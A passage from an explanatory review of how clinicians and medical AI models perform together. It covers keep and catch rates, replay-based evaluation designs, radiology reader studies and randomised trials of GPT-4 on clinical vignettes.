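The rates may well change, though, because radiologists who notice that the model is nearly always right have less reason to check it. If their catch rate falls to 10%, joint accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.841. The model's accuracy has risen by 5 points, but joint accuracy has risen by only 1.9 and is now 10.9 points below the model's.

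This calculation leaves the keep rate at 88%, although greater trust would probably raise it too. The better model is right 19 times for every error, so a rise of about one point in the keep rate would offset the 20-point fall in the catch rate. Trusting a very good model more is often sensible on accuracy alone. It looks less sensible if the errors that radiologists stop catching are missed cancers and the correct outputs they stop wrongly changing are all-clears.

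### Why the two accuracies do not give the keep and catch rates

The accuracy of the model and the accuracy of the clinician, which many studies report, are not enough to work out k and c. In the knee MRI and small bowel studies in the table, the clinicians had similar scores alone (0.76 and 0.78), as did the models (0.80 and 0.81). But the counts give a keep rate of 80% for the knee scans and 90% for the small bowel videos, and a catch rate of 66% for the knee scans and 39% for the small bowel videos.

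One reason is that the two accuracies don't show whether the clinician and the model fail on the same cases. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images and the radiologist is wrong on 250, the radiologist alone might correctly read all 100 of the images the model got wrong, or none of them. If their errors were independent, the radiologist would correctly read about 75 of those images.

It is often wrong to assume that a clinician's errors are independent of the model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that people's errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated with those of language models. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. In the paper's mathematical model, someone unsure of the AI's quality can always benefit from it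 if its errors are negatively correlated with their own. If the errors are positively correlated, a benefit is guaranteed only if the AI is stronger or the human weaker. The paper did not use clinical data, but errors in radiology could also be positively correlated if radiologists and models both tend to miss faint cancers.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. A second flag raises the chance to 83.1% if the two make their errors independently, but leaves it at 6.5% if they always flag the same people. In that case, a physician who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would be far too confident. The paper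 therefore argues that a model's own score can be a misleading guide to its value as an assistant, because a model can improve by getting better at reading evidence that the expert already reads well.

Seeing the model's answer may stop people from correcting errors they could otherwise have caught. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) collected ratings on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks outside medicine. On 12.7% of the items, groups of people working without help were right and the AI was wrong, so always picking whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But people who received AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller possible gain, on 8.9% of items. When the AI's confidence was low, showing people its top two answers raised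 their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, which raises the keep rate.

Both rates also depend on the setting. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received advice from an AI that was 85% accurate. When other people could see how much they relied on it, about one in four of the workers who would otherwise have exceeded 85% accuracy with its help no longer did. A radiologist whose colleagues can see every AI flag they accept might likewise reject good advice in order to look independent. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure, training and the speed of the interaction among the factors that influence reliance, and links harder tasks to more over-reliance.

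Case mix matters because each rate is an average across cases. Suppose radiologists catch 40% of the model's false alarms and 10% of its missed cancers. If two-thirds of the model's errors are false alarms, the overall catch rate is 30%. At a clinic where two-thirds of the errors are missed cancers, equally skilled radiologists would have an overall catch rate of 20%.

The AI's role also affects how much people rely on it. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer, one that only supplied analysis, and a "devil's advocate" that argued against the person's view. The recommender reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, while the devil's advocate did the opposite. The analyst reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance when the AI performed poorly.

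### The two gains

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to keep a joint workflow, based on two gains. The first is the average result of the clinician and model together minus the clinician's result alone. The second is that same average minus the model's result alone. The workflow is worth keeping only if both gains are above zero, or above any minimum improvement the hospital has set.

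In the X-ray example, assisted clinicians score 0.072 higher than clinicians alone but 0.078 lower than the model alone, so the workflow fails. The same pattern appeared in all six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed.

In routine use, a hospital can observe only the combined result of the clinician and the model. Once a radiologist has read an image with the AI's flag on screen, nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Finding out requires a replay, in which a clinician, preferably one who has not seen the flag, reads the case without AI. The model's own result is easy to get if the software stores its original output. Getting it can take much more work if the clinician and the AI worked through the case together, because someone then has to run the AI again from the start.

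### Choosing which cases to replay

Replaying every case both ways could cost more than the answer is worth. Khosravi and Huo propose TEAM-DESIGN, a method for spending a limited budget. It begins with a small pilot in which the pair, the clinician alone and the model alone all handle the same cases. The pilot gives a rough estimate of each gain and shows which kinds of case make unaided results hard to predict from recorded information.

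Every other case then gets two probabilities, one for a replay by a clinician alone and one for a replay by the model alone. Each probability follows a square-root rule:

replay probability = √(λ × s / (η × d² × cost))

Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, and d is the estimated distance between the gain and the minimum gain the hospital requires. The weight λ favours the comparison that needs more evidence, and η keeps spending within the budget. The method also caps the probability at 1 and sets a minimum so that every case has some chance of a replay. Other things being equal, a case that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely to be replayed.

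The distance d matters because small gains are harder to establish. With equally noisy data, confirming a gain of 1 point takes 64 times as many cases as confirming a gain of 8 points. Both gains have to pass, so extra evidence for the larger gain can't make up for weak evidence for the smaller one.

The hospital draws the replays at random and uses the recorded probabilities to correct for the cases it skipped. Suppose the pair was right on a case, scored as 1, and the pilot predicts 0.7 for a clinician alone. Without a replay, the estimated gain on that case is 0.3. If the case had a one-in-five chance of a replay and was drawn, the hospital corrects the estimate by five times the prediction error. The estimate becomes 0.3 + 5 × 0.7, or 3.8, if the clinician alone is wrong, and 0.3 − 5 × 0.3, or −1.2, if the clinician alone is right. Over many draws, including those that skip the case,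 the estimates average to the true gains of 1 and 0. Poor predictions from the pilot therefore make the result less precise but don't bias it.

The hospital concludes that the pair beats both alternatives only if the lower 95% confidence bound on each gain exceeds that gain's minimum. In simulations where one gain was much harder to establish, TEAM-DESIGN correctly led to that conclusion in 77.1% of runs. At the same cost, the rate was 65.1% for Neyman allocation, a standard method that replays more cases where results are uncertain and cheap to obtain. When one gain was zero, TEAM-DESIGN gave a false positive in fewer than 4% of runs.

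The order reversed when the two gains were about equally hard to establish. TEAM-DESIGN succeeded 39.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Neyman allocation and 43.7% for replaying all cases at the same rate. Its main advantage comes from moving the budget to where it is more useful, and here there was no better place to move it. With 1,000 cases instead of 3,000, it did no better than the simpler methods even when one gain was harder to establish.

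A test based on a real chest X-ray study also had mixed results. Khosravi and Huo kept the study's cases, readers and costs but shifted the average results to make the decision close. With a fifth of the full replay budget, TEAM-DESIGN's typical error on the gain that was harder to estimate was about 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for Neyman allocation. But the true gain was only 1 point, and TEAM-DESIGN did not reach the right decision more often. Even replaying every case gave a conclusive answer in only 9% of runs. A hospital facing such a close decision needs more cases. A hospital whose model clearly outperforms the clinician-model pair could show this with simple random sampling.

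### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Replays assume that the hospital can eventually establish the right answer for each case, but sometimes the clinician's decision makes this impossible. If a doctor gives a patient an antibiotic and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) use a randomised design in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A person makes every decision but sees the AI's recommendation only in randomly selected cases. A decision counts as correct if it was appropriate given what would have happened without the intervention, such as an antibiotic.

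This design can measure the difference in error rates between assisted and unassisted decisions, but not either rate in full. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients with the AI's advice and 1,000 without. They correctly leave 620 patients untreated with the advice and 600 without it. Because patients are randomised, both groups contain about the same number who don't need treatment. The 20 extra correct decisions therefore mean about 20 fewer needless treatments, although nobody can identify those patients. Missed treatments are easier to count because doctors can see which untreated patients become ill.

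The model alone is harder to assess because the doctor makes every final decision. When the model recommends no treatment and the doctor treats anyway, the outcome without treatment is unknown. The method can then only set upper and lower limits on how the model compares with the doctor, and these limits are furthest apart when such disagreements are common. However, researchers can use the same data to assess any algorithm, including one the doctors never saw.

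The main assumptions are these:

- Provision of the advice is random, or depends only on recorded facts about the case, and every case has some chance of being in either group.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A doctor who tells a patient that "the AI flagged you" could break this assumption if the patient then behaves differently.
- Advice on one case does not affect decisions on others. This may be hard to maintain in a clinic, where doctors can learn from the AI and apply the lesson to patients in the unassisted group.

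Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the method on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, using interim data on 1,891 arrests. A risk score recommended either cash bail or release without payment. Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and the score alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Courts differ from clinics in many ways, so the result is limited evidence about medical AI, but it shows that a model alone does not always make better decisions than a person.

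The study also varied the weight given to each kind of error. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the data favoured the judge over the score if unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a wrongful release. At lower weights the result was unclear. A hospital would similarly have to decide how heavily to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary scans before it could say which arrangement was best.

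### The pair or the model as the main unit of evaluation

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want AI researchers to make human-AI teams a central focus of evaluation. They argue that testing AI alone against people alone encourages developers to build AI that replaces workers, and gives little credit for asking good questions, expressing uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, make a similar case for medicine, saying the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, and under what conditions.

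This is a good argument for testing the pair, since a patient receives the pair's decision. But Hekler and Buettner's question covers only the first of the two gains. In the X-ray example, the answer would be yes, and the hospital would never learn that its radiologists were replacing 108 correct outputs with wrong decisions while correcting only 30 errors.

A joint score also does not show what needs fixing. The pair would score 0.822 with either the original figures or a model accuracy of 80%, a keep rate of 95% and a catch rate of 31%. A hospital with the original figures should look at why its radiologists reject good advice, while one with the second set would probably gain more from a better model.

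Speed is another reason to keep testing the model alone. A developer can run a new version on thousands of stored images overnight, but a study with radiologists may take months. Clinicians also vary in skill and in how well they work with AI, which makes results harder to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this and propose three levels of testing. Quick tests of the model alone would come first, then tests with simulated users, then studies with real people for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias. That is a serious weakness when estimating a catch rate, which may depend on both.

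For a tool that advises a clinician, the performance of the clinician and model as a pair seems a better basis than the model's own accuracy for the final decision on whether to use it. The model's own accuracy is still needed to calculate the pair's gain over the model alone, and to notice when an update has changed the tool enough to require a new study of the pair.

### Reasons to keep a clinician other than accuracy

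A hospital might reasonably keep a radiologist in the workflow even if the model alone scored higher, partly because a named clinician can explain a decision to the patient and answer for it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that in many settings people remain accountable for the final decision when they use AI. This accountability is less useful if the clinician approves nearly everything without checking, because the clinician can then be blamed for the model's errors but will rarely catch them.

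Patients may also refuse care that no human has reviewed. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey of 11,004 US adults in which 60% were uncomfortable with providers relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment. In a dermatology survey, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor the clinician could trace how it reached a decision. Yet when participants in a UK citizens' jury study had to choose between accuracy and explainability in healthcare, 86–92% preferred the more accurate system. These preferences seem to depend on how researchers ask the question. They also support telling patients about the trade-off and asking for their consent. A hospital can't do that honestly unless it knows how much human review raises or lowers accuracy.

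The clinician may also know things that the model does not, such as how the patient looks today or what they said about an old injury. Unlike accountability and consent, this advantage should appear in the accuracy figures, because the extra information ought to help the clinician catch the model's errors. A study that gives radiologists only the image may therefore underestimate the catch rate they would achieve in a clinic.

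## Reader studies: the same cases judged with and without the model

A reader study is the usual way to measure clinicians alone, clinicians using the model, and the model alone on the same cases. The clinicians, called readers, judge past cases, so a mistake such as following a wrong flag from the model doesn't affect any patient's treatment.

### How a multi-reader, multi-case study works

The standard reader study uses a multi-reader, multi-case design. A manufacturer testing the X-ray tool would collect archived images that the developers had not used in training and establish a reference standard for each. It would then recruit radiologists like those who will use the tool and have each of them read every image twice, once without the model's flags and once with them. A gap between the two readings, called the washout, gives the radiologists time to forget the images and the flags.

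*Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, from 2023, is a large reader study. Thirty-two radiologists each read 2,848 brain scans without the model, rating their confidence in 214 possible findings on a seven-point scale. After a washout period and training in how to use the model, they read all the scans again with its output on screen. The two rounds produced more than 182,000 readings.

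Using the same cases in both conditions matters because some images are much harder than others. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024), 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then a different 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and the time they took fell from 3,279 seconds to 1,926. The AI may have caused both changes, but the second set may have been easier, or the radiologists may have become faster and more accurate after an hour's practice.

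Practice can bias the comparison even when the cases are the same. All the radiologists in the brain scan study read without the model first, so anything they learned about the task before the second reading counts as a benefit of the model. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) avoided this by making assisted and unassisted readings equally likely to come first. But it had only three radiologists and 50 X-rays, and spread the sessions over several days instead of using a formal washout. *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance* (2024) left about 12 months between readings, which makes it very unlikely that its nine readers remembered individual images.

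The analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of readers as well as the choice of cases. If a study measures the gain from assistance for every reader on every case, a simple formula for the uncertainty in the average gain is:

standard error = √(V<sub>reader</sub> / readers + V<sub>case</sub> / cases + V<sub>rest</sub> / (readers × cases))

The three V terms are the variances in the gain between readers, between cases and from all other sources. Suppose their standard deviations are 4, 10 and 40 percentage points. With 10 radiologists and 100 images, the standard error is √(1.6 + 1 + 1.6), or about 2.0 points. An analyst who treated the 1,000 pairs of readings as independent would get 1.3 points, and might report a 3-point gain as clear when it could easily be due to chance. Using 1,000 images would reduce the correct standard error to 1.4 points, but it could not fall below about 1.3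 with only ten radiologists, however many images they read.

Regulators have practical reasons to accept this design, which the FDA's draft treats as the typical main test for imaging aids. It tests the intended users as well as the model, and it costs far less than following patients. It also makes rare diseases easier to study. If 2% of people screened have cancer, a screening study needs about 5,000 people to include 100 cancers, while a manufacturer can select 100 cancer cases from an archive. Hekler and Buettner add that testing physicians together with AI fits regulators' demand for human oversight. They think reader studies that only compare AI with physicians give limited insight into clinical usefulness.

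### Six settings compared with both alternatives

Few reader studies report whether the assisted clinician also outperforms the model alone. Khosravi and Huo calculated their two gains, over the clinician alone and over the model alone, for 8,723 assisted readings from two studies. One is a chest X-ray study whose data Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) released in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. In the other, by Chanda and colleagues (2024), dermatologists diagnosed melanoma.

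The score for each reading is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Setting | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over model alone | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays without patient history (design 2) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 1,980 |
| X-rays and patient history (design 2) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 1,977 |
| X-rays without patient history (design 3) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 875 |
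| X-rays and patient history (design 3) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 875 |
| Melanoma, plain AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma, AI that explains its output | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 1,508 |

The assisted clinician scores between the clinician alone and the model alone in all six settings, but the differences vary widely. A gain of 0.0056 is about what a radiologist would get by lowering a stated probability from 20% to 18.5% for a patient who doesn't have the disease. The melanoma gain of 0.0836 is closer to lowering it from 50% to 41%.

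Four of the six gains over the clinician are statistically clear, with a lower 95% confidence bound above zero. The two exceptions are the chest X-ray settings in which radiologists had the patient's history, which are probably the most relevant to a hospital because radiologists there usually have some history. The shortfalls against the model are between 1.9 and 3.2 standard errors, so each is fairly convincing on its own, though the one for melanoma with plain AI support is the least so.

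These standard errors allow for differences between readers but not for the choice of cases, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The six settings are also not independent, because four use the same chest X-ray model and draw on the same collection of cases, and the other two come from a single melanoma study. The score penalises badly judged probabilities as well as wrong answers, so part of the models' lead may come from better probability estimates rather than from finding more disease.

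In the melanoma study, dermatologists scored slightly lower when the AI explained its output than when it did not. The table gives no standard error for this difference, so it would be rash to conclude that explanations do harm. Chanda and colleagues had reported that explanations increased trust and confidence, but the greater confidence evidently did not bring a visible gain in accuracy.

People working with AI sometimes do better than either people or AI alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark, designed for collaboration, on which people working with AI passed 31% of the tasks, people alone passed 19% and the AI alone passed less than 1%. The AI was far weaker than the people on this benchmark, whereas it was stronger than them in the clinical settings.

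### The radiology experiment behind the chest X-ray figures

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the chest X-ray study in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read cases from a pool of 324 past cases in Stanford's health system. The model was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several conditions.

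Radiologists read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's history, the X-ray with the model's probabilities, and the X-ray with both. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 cases, 15 under each condition, with no repeats |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 cases under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
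| 3 | 35 | 50 cases without the model, then the same 50 with it |

Memory can't affect the results of design 1, but the design doesn't show how the same radiologist judges a case with and without help. Design 2 does, if the washout works. It seems to have worked, since radiologists moved towards the model's probability when it was on screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session. In design 3, radiologists read each case unaided before seeing the model's answer, so memory of the answer can't affect that reading. However, any improvement might come from looking at the image a second time.

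Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York set the reference standard by judging every case with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. No better standard was available for many of the conditions. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. Agarwal and colleagues note that the FDA frequently uses similar panels when it evaluates medical AI. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with experienced specialists, and a reader who spotted something the panel missed would be marked wrong. The main results held when the standard was set in several other ways.

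CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the model's output with a radiologist's unaided reading reached 0.88, so each contained useful information that the other lacked.

Radiologists who could see the model's output did not achieve that gain. The average gap between their probability and the model's shrank by 18%, so they did take it into account, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly and they took about 4% longer. Access to the patient's history, which the model was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

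This result and Khosravi and Huo's small positive gains both suggest that CheXpert's average benefit to these radiologists was very small at most. Khosravi and Huo used a different score, left out design 1, and did not allow for the choice of cases in their standard errors, while Agarwal and colleagues allowed for both readers and cases.

### Why the model's probabilities did not help more

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the model when its predicted probability of a condition was very low, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with the model when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

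If radiologists had weighed the evidence correctly, extra information could not have made their decisions worse on average for any of these groups. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

log odds with AI = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The experiment suggested that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the paper calls automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. It also suggested that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their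 own, although both came largely from the same image.

A made-up case shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of cancer, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's output is four times as common in patients with cancer as in patients without it. But the output mostly reflects a shadow the radiologist has already considered, so it adds a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The correct odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a 27% chance. A radiologist who forgets the overlap but gives the AI only half weight (b = 0.5) arrives at odds of 0.25 × √4 = 0.5, or a 33% chance. If the hospital orders a scan at 30%, this patient gets an unnecessary scan because of the AI, even though the radiologist gave the AI too little weight.

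Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a radiologist's sole mistake is giving the AI too little weight, assistance can only help. With that mistake alone, the radiologist in the example would stop at 23%, having moved in the right direction but not far enough. Assistance can do harm when radiologists ignore the overlap, so a training course that simply urged them to trust the model more could make some of their decisions worse.

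Agarwal and colleagues calculate from their estimates that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to a radiologist working without the model or to the model alone, and rarely to a radiologist using the model. Many more cases would go to radiologists using the model if they combined its evidence with their own correctly. The pair therefore did poorly partly because of how these radiologists used bare probabilities, after written instructions, a video and 50 example cases. Better training, or a display that marked the suspicious area, might change the result. A more accurate model than CheXpert would also change the figures, but would not by itself teach radiologists to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own.

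### How unevenly radiologists benefit

An average benefit near zero could mean that the model hardly affects anyone, or that it helps some radiologists and harms others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data from 140 radiologists in designs 1 and 2. With the model, the change in a radiologist's average error, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. Their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the changes were modest but not trivial. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the changes ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

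Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how the model would affect a radiologist's performance. A hospital therefore could not rely on these characteristics to tell in advance who would benefit.

That last finding goes against a common belief that AI helps weaker readers most, and Yu and colleagues show how a study could wrongly support it. Some radiologists do badly on their unaided cases through bad luck. They tend to do better next time with or without AI, and the improvement looks like a benefit from AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more, and the relationship was highly significant. It was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

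The size of the model's error better predicted how its assistance affected radiologists. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, although such large errors were rare. Radiologists evidently could not always tell good output from bad. Yu and colleagues warn against using this pattern to infer how readers think, because the model's error varies with the difficulty of the case and the reader's own opinion.

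Later work has not found a reliable way to identify which radiologists will benefit. Agarwal and colleagues' August 2026 paper still cites the 2024 analysis as evidence that a radiologist's characteristics do not predict the effect. Differences between professions may predict it, however. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) tested six groups of readers with varying experience on X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. Without help, the groups' AUCs ranged from 0.607 to 0.908, while the software alone scored 0.965, so the weakest group had far more room to improve than the strongest.

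Recruitment therefore matters, because a manufacturer that tests its tool on junior doctors may find a gain that a department of specialists would not get. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response on a representative set of cases before deciding who should have the tool. That would be the most direct evidence, but a hospital would need many cases per radiologist to distinguish a real difference of a point or so from chance.

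### Evidence from many studies together

The results of individual reader studies depend heavily on the model, the task and the readers, so it helps to look across studies. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 empirical studies of human-AI teams in health care. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but complementarity appeared less often than expected. Qian does not report how often.

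Liu and colleagues also found that teams did better with simultaneous review, where clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, than with a sequential hand-off. A study in which clinicians must finish their assessment before seeing the output may therefore underestimate a tool whose output they will see from the start in practice. But studies of the two arrangements may also differ in their tasks and tools, so comparing both arrangements within one study would give better evidence.

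*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the general meta-analysis described earlier, is the forerunner of this work. Its 370 results come from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about the language models that clinicians use now.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the conclusion that, on average, human-AI combinations do worse than the better of the two alone. It reanalyses the studies in the meta-analysis and argues that the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. People are unlikely to use an AI well if they have little chance to learn when it is right. The argument seems relevant to radiology, where a reader in a typical study uses an unfamiliar model for only a few sessions.

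### Conditions that differ from a working clinic

Researchers usually enrich the set with diseased cases to get precise results from a manageable number of readings. In the collapsed lung study, 52 of the 125 X-rays, or 42%, showed a collapsed lung. A tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would have a positive predictive value of 87% on that set, compared with 16% in the earlier screening example, where 2% of people had cancer. Missed disease would make up 42% of its errors on the enriched set but only 2% in screening. An overall catch rate from such a study therefore combines missed disease and false alarms in very different proportions from those in screening. Readers who come to expect disease in nearly half the images may also be more likely to report it.

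Readers also know that they are in a study and that no patient is waiting, which could make them more or less careful than usual. Agarwal and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. The radiologists in their experiment were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care, and paying some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the experiment had no explicit time limit, so it can't show how the same people would treat the model's output at the end of a long shift with a queue of unread images.

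Missing context can also distort the comparison. In the brain scan study, radiologists saw the patient's age, sex and the reason for the scan, but no previous reports or images. An old image is often the quickest way to find out whether a suspicious spot is new. Agarwal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing patients who had no earlier X-rays, so their results may not apply to patients who return for follow-up.

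A reader study also ends when the radiologist gives an answer. It can show that a radiologist found more cancers, but it takes trials on real patients to show that they began treatment sooner or lived longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams, but that the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or health systems.

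Finally, reader studies are too short to show how people adapt to a tool. Design 2 of the chest X-ray experiment ran for at least six weeks, which is long for this kind of research, and each radiologist completed 240 readings. But Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists got better at using the model over time, because the random order of the conditions prevented that analysis. After a year with the same tool, a radiologist might have learned to recognise its typical mistakes or stopped looking for them.

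## Randomised trials on written and simulated cases

The models in the reader studies mostly score images. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes text in reply to written instructions, called a prompt. Doctors can ask it open questions, such as what might be causing a patient's symptoms and what to do next. Researchers have tested this kind of help mainly in randomised trials on written cases.

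### The design of the trials

Researchers write short accounts of patients, called vignettes, usually based on real cases. They randomly assign clinicians to work through the vignettes with or without a language model, so that the two groups are similar on average. Graders mark the answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, without knowing which group each answer came from. The researchers also give the vignettes to the model on its own, and its answers are marked in the same way.

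In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored doctors' answers with a 19-mark rubric. Doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 marks, so a doctor who got only that wrong would still score 89%. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that doctors diagnosed three in four patients correctly.

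The score for the model working alone usually comes from very few cases. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 three times on each of six vignettes, which gave 18 answers. More runs would have shown how much its answers vary on those six vignettes, but not how well it would do on other cases.

Some later trials also recorded doctors' first answers before they saw the model's output, which helps separate errors the model caused from errors the doctors would have made anyway.

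### GPT-4 on diagnosis and treatment

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 US doctors, about half of them still in training. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. One group also had GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated lead over the doctors without it was 16 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). GPT-4 was probably better than the doctors on these vignettes, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

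*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that this result rules out a large benefit from access to GPT-4 but not a modest one. Lack of use doesn't explain the small gain, because all 22 surviving transcripts from the GPT-4 group show doctors using it. Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompts might have helped, but the trial did not test this.

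Goh and colleagues had a more encouraging result in their next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). They gave 92 doctors five vignettes about treatment and testing decisions, which often have no single right answer. The doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers. For each case, five experts agreed on a rubric that gave credit for any reasonable choice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper, that a score of 40% on such a broad rubric is neither a pass nor a fail.

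Doctors scored a mean of 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, and the adjusted gain was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. But the interval for the difference ran from 9 points in the model's favour to 7 points in the doctors' favour, so either could be better.

Part of the gain may come from longer answers. The rubric gave marks for good points and deducted none for bad ones, which favours writing more, and language models tend to write a lot. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

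A rubric without penalties could hide dangerous advice, so the graders rated possible harm separately. They judged 12.7% of assisted answers and 14.3% of unassisted ones to have a medium or high likelihood of causing harm. The share that could cause severe harm was also about the same, at 7.7% with assistance and 7.5% without. With fewer than 200 answers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

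### Whether the doctor or the model should go first

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) redesigned how doctors and GPT-4 worked together, in response to the performance gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner and tested this approach with 70 doctors, using the same vignettes and rubric as the 2024 diagnostic trial.

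In the AI-first workflow, doctors pasted the case into the chat and could read the model's assessment before writing their own. In the AI-second workflow, they first answered using their usual references, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model generated its own assessment and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctors' answers, with comments on each. The doctors then kept or revised their original answers.

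Doctors scored 85% in the AI-first workflow, 82% in the AI-second workflow and 75% with usual resources. The 3-point difference between the two AI workflows could easily be due to chance. Everett and colleagues give the model's score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results section. They found no significant difference between the model and the assisted doctors.

The 75% is the average score of the AI-second doctors' first answers, not the score of a separate control group. People who know that help is coming may put less effort into a first attempt, which would exaggerate the gain. This effect was probably small here, because doctors in the control group of the 2024 trial scored a median of 74% on the same vignettes.

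The order may matter more for the decisions that affect patients most. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher than AI-second doctors on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model still helped the AI-second group, raising this part of the score in 52 cases and lowering it in 12.

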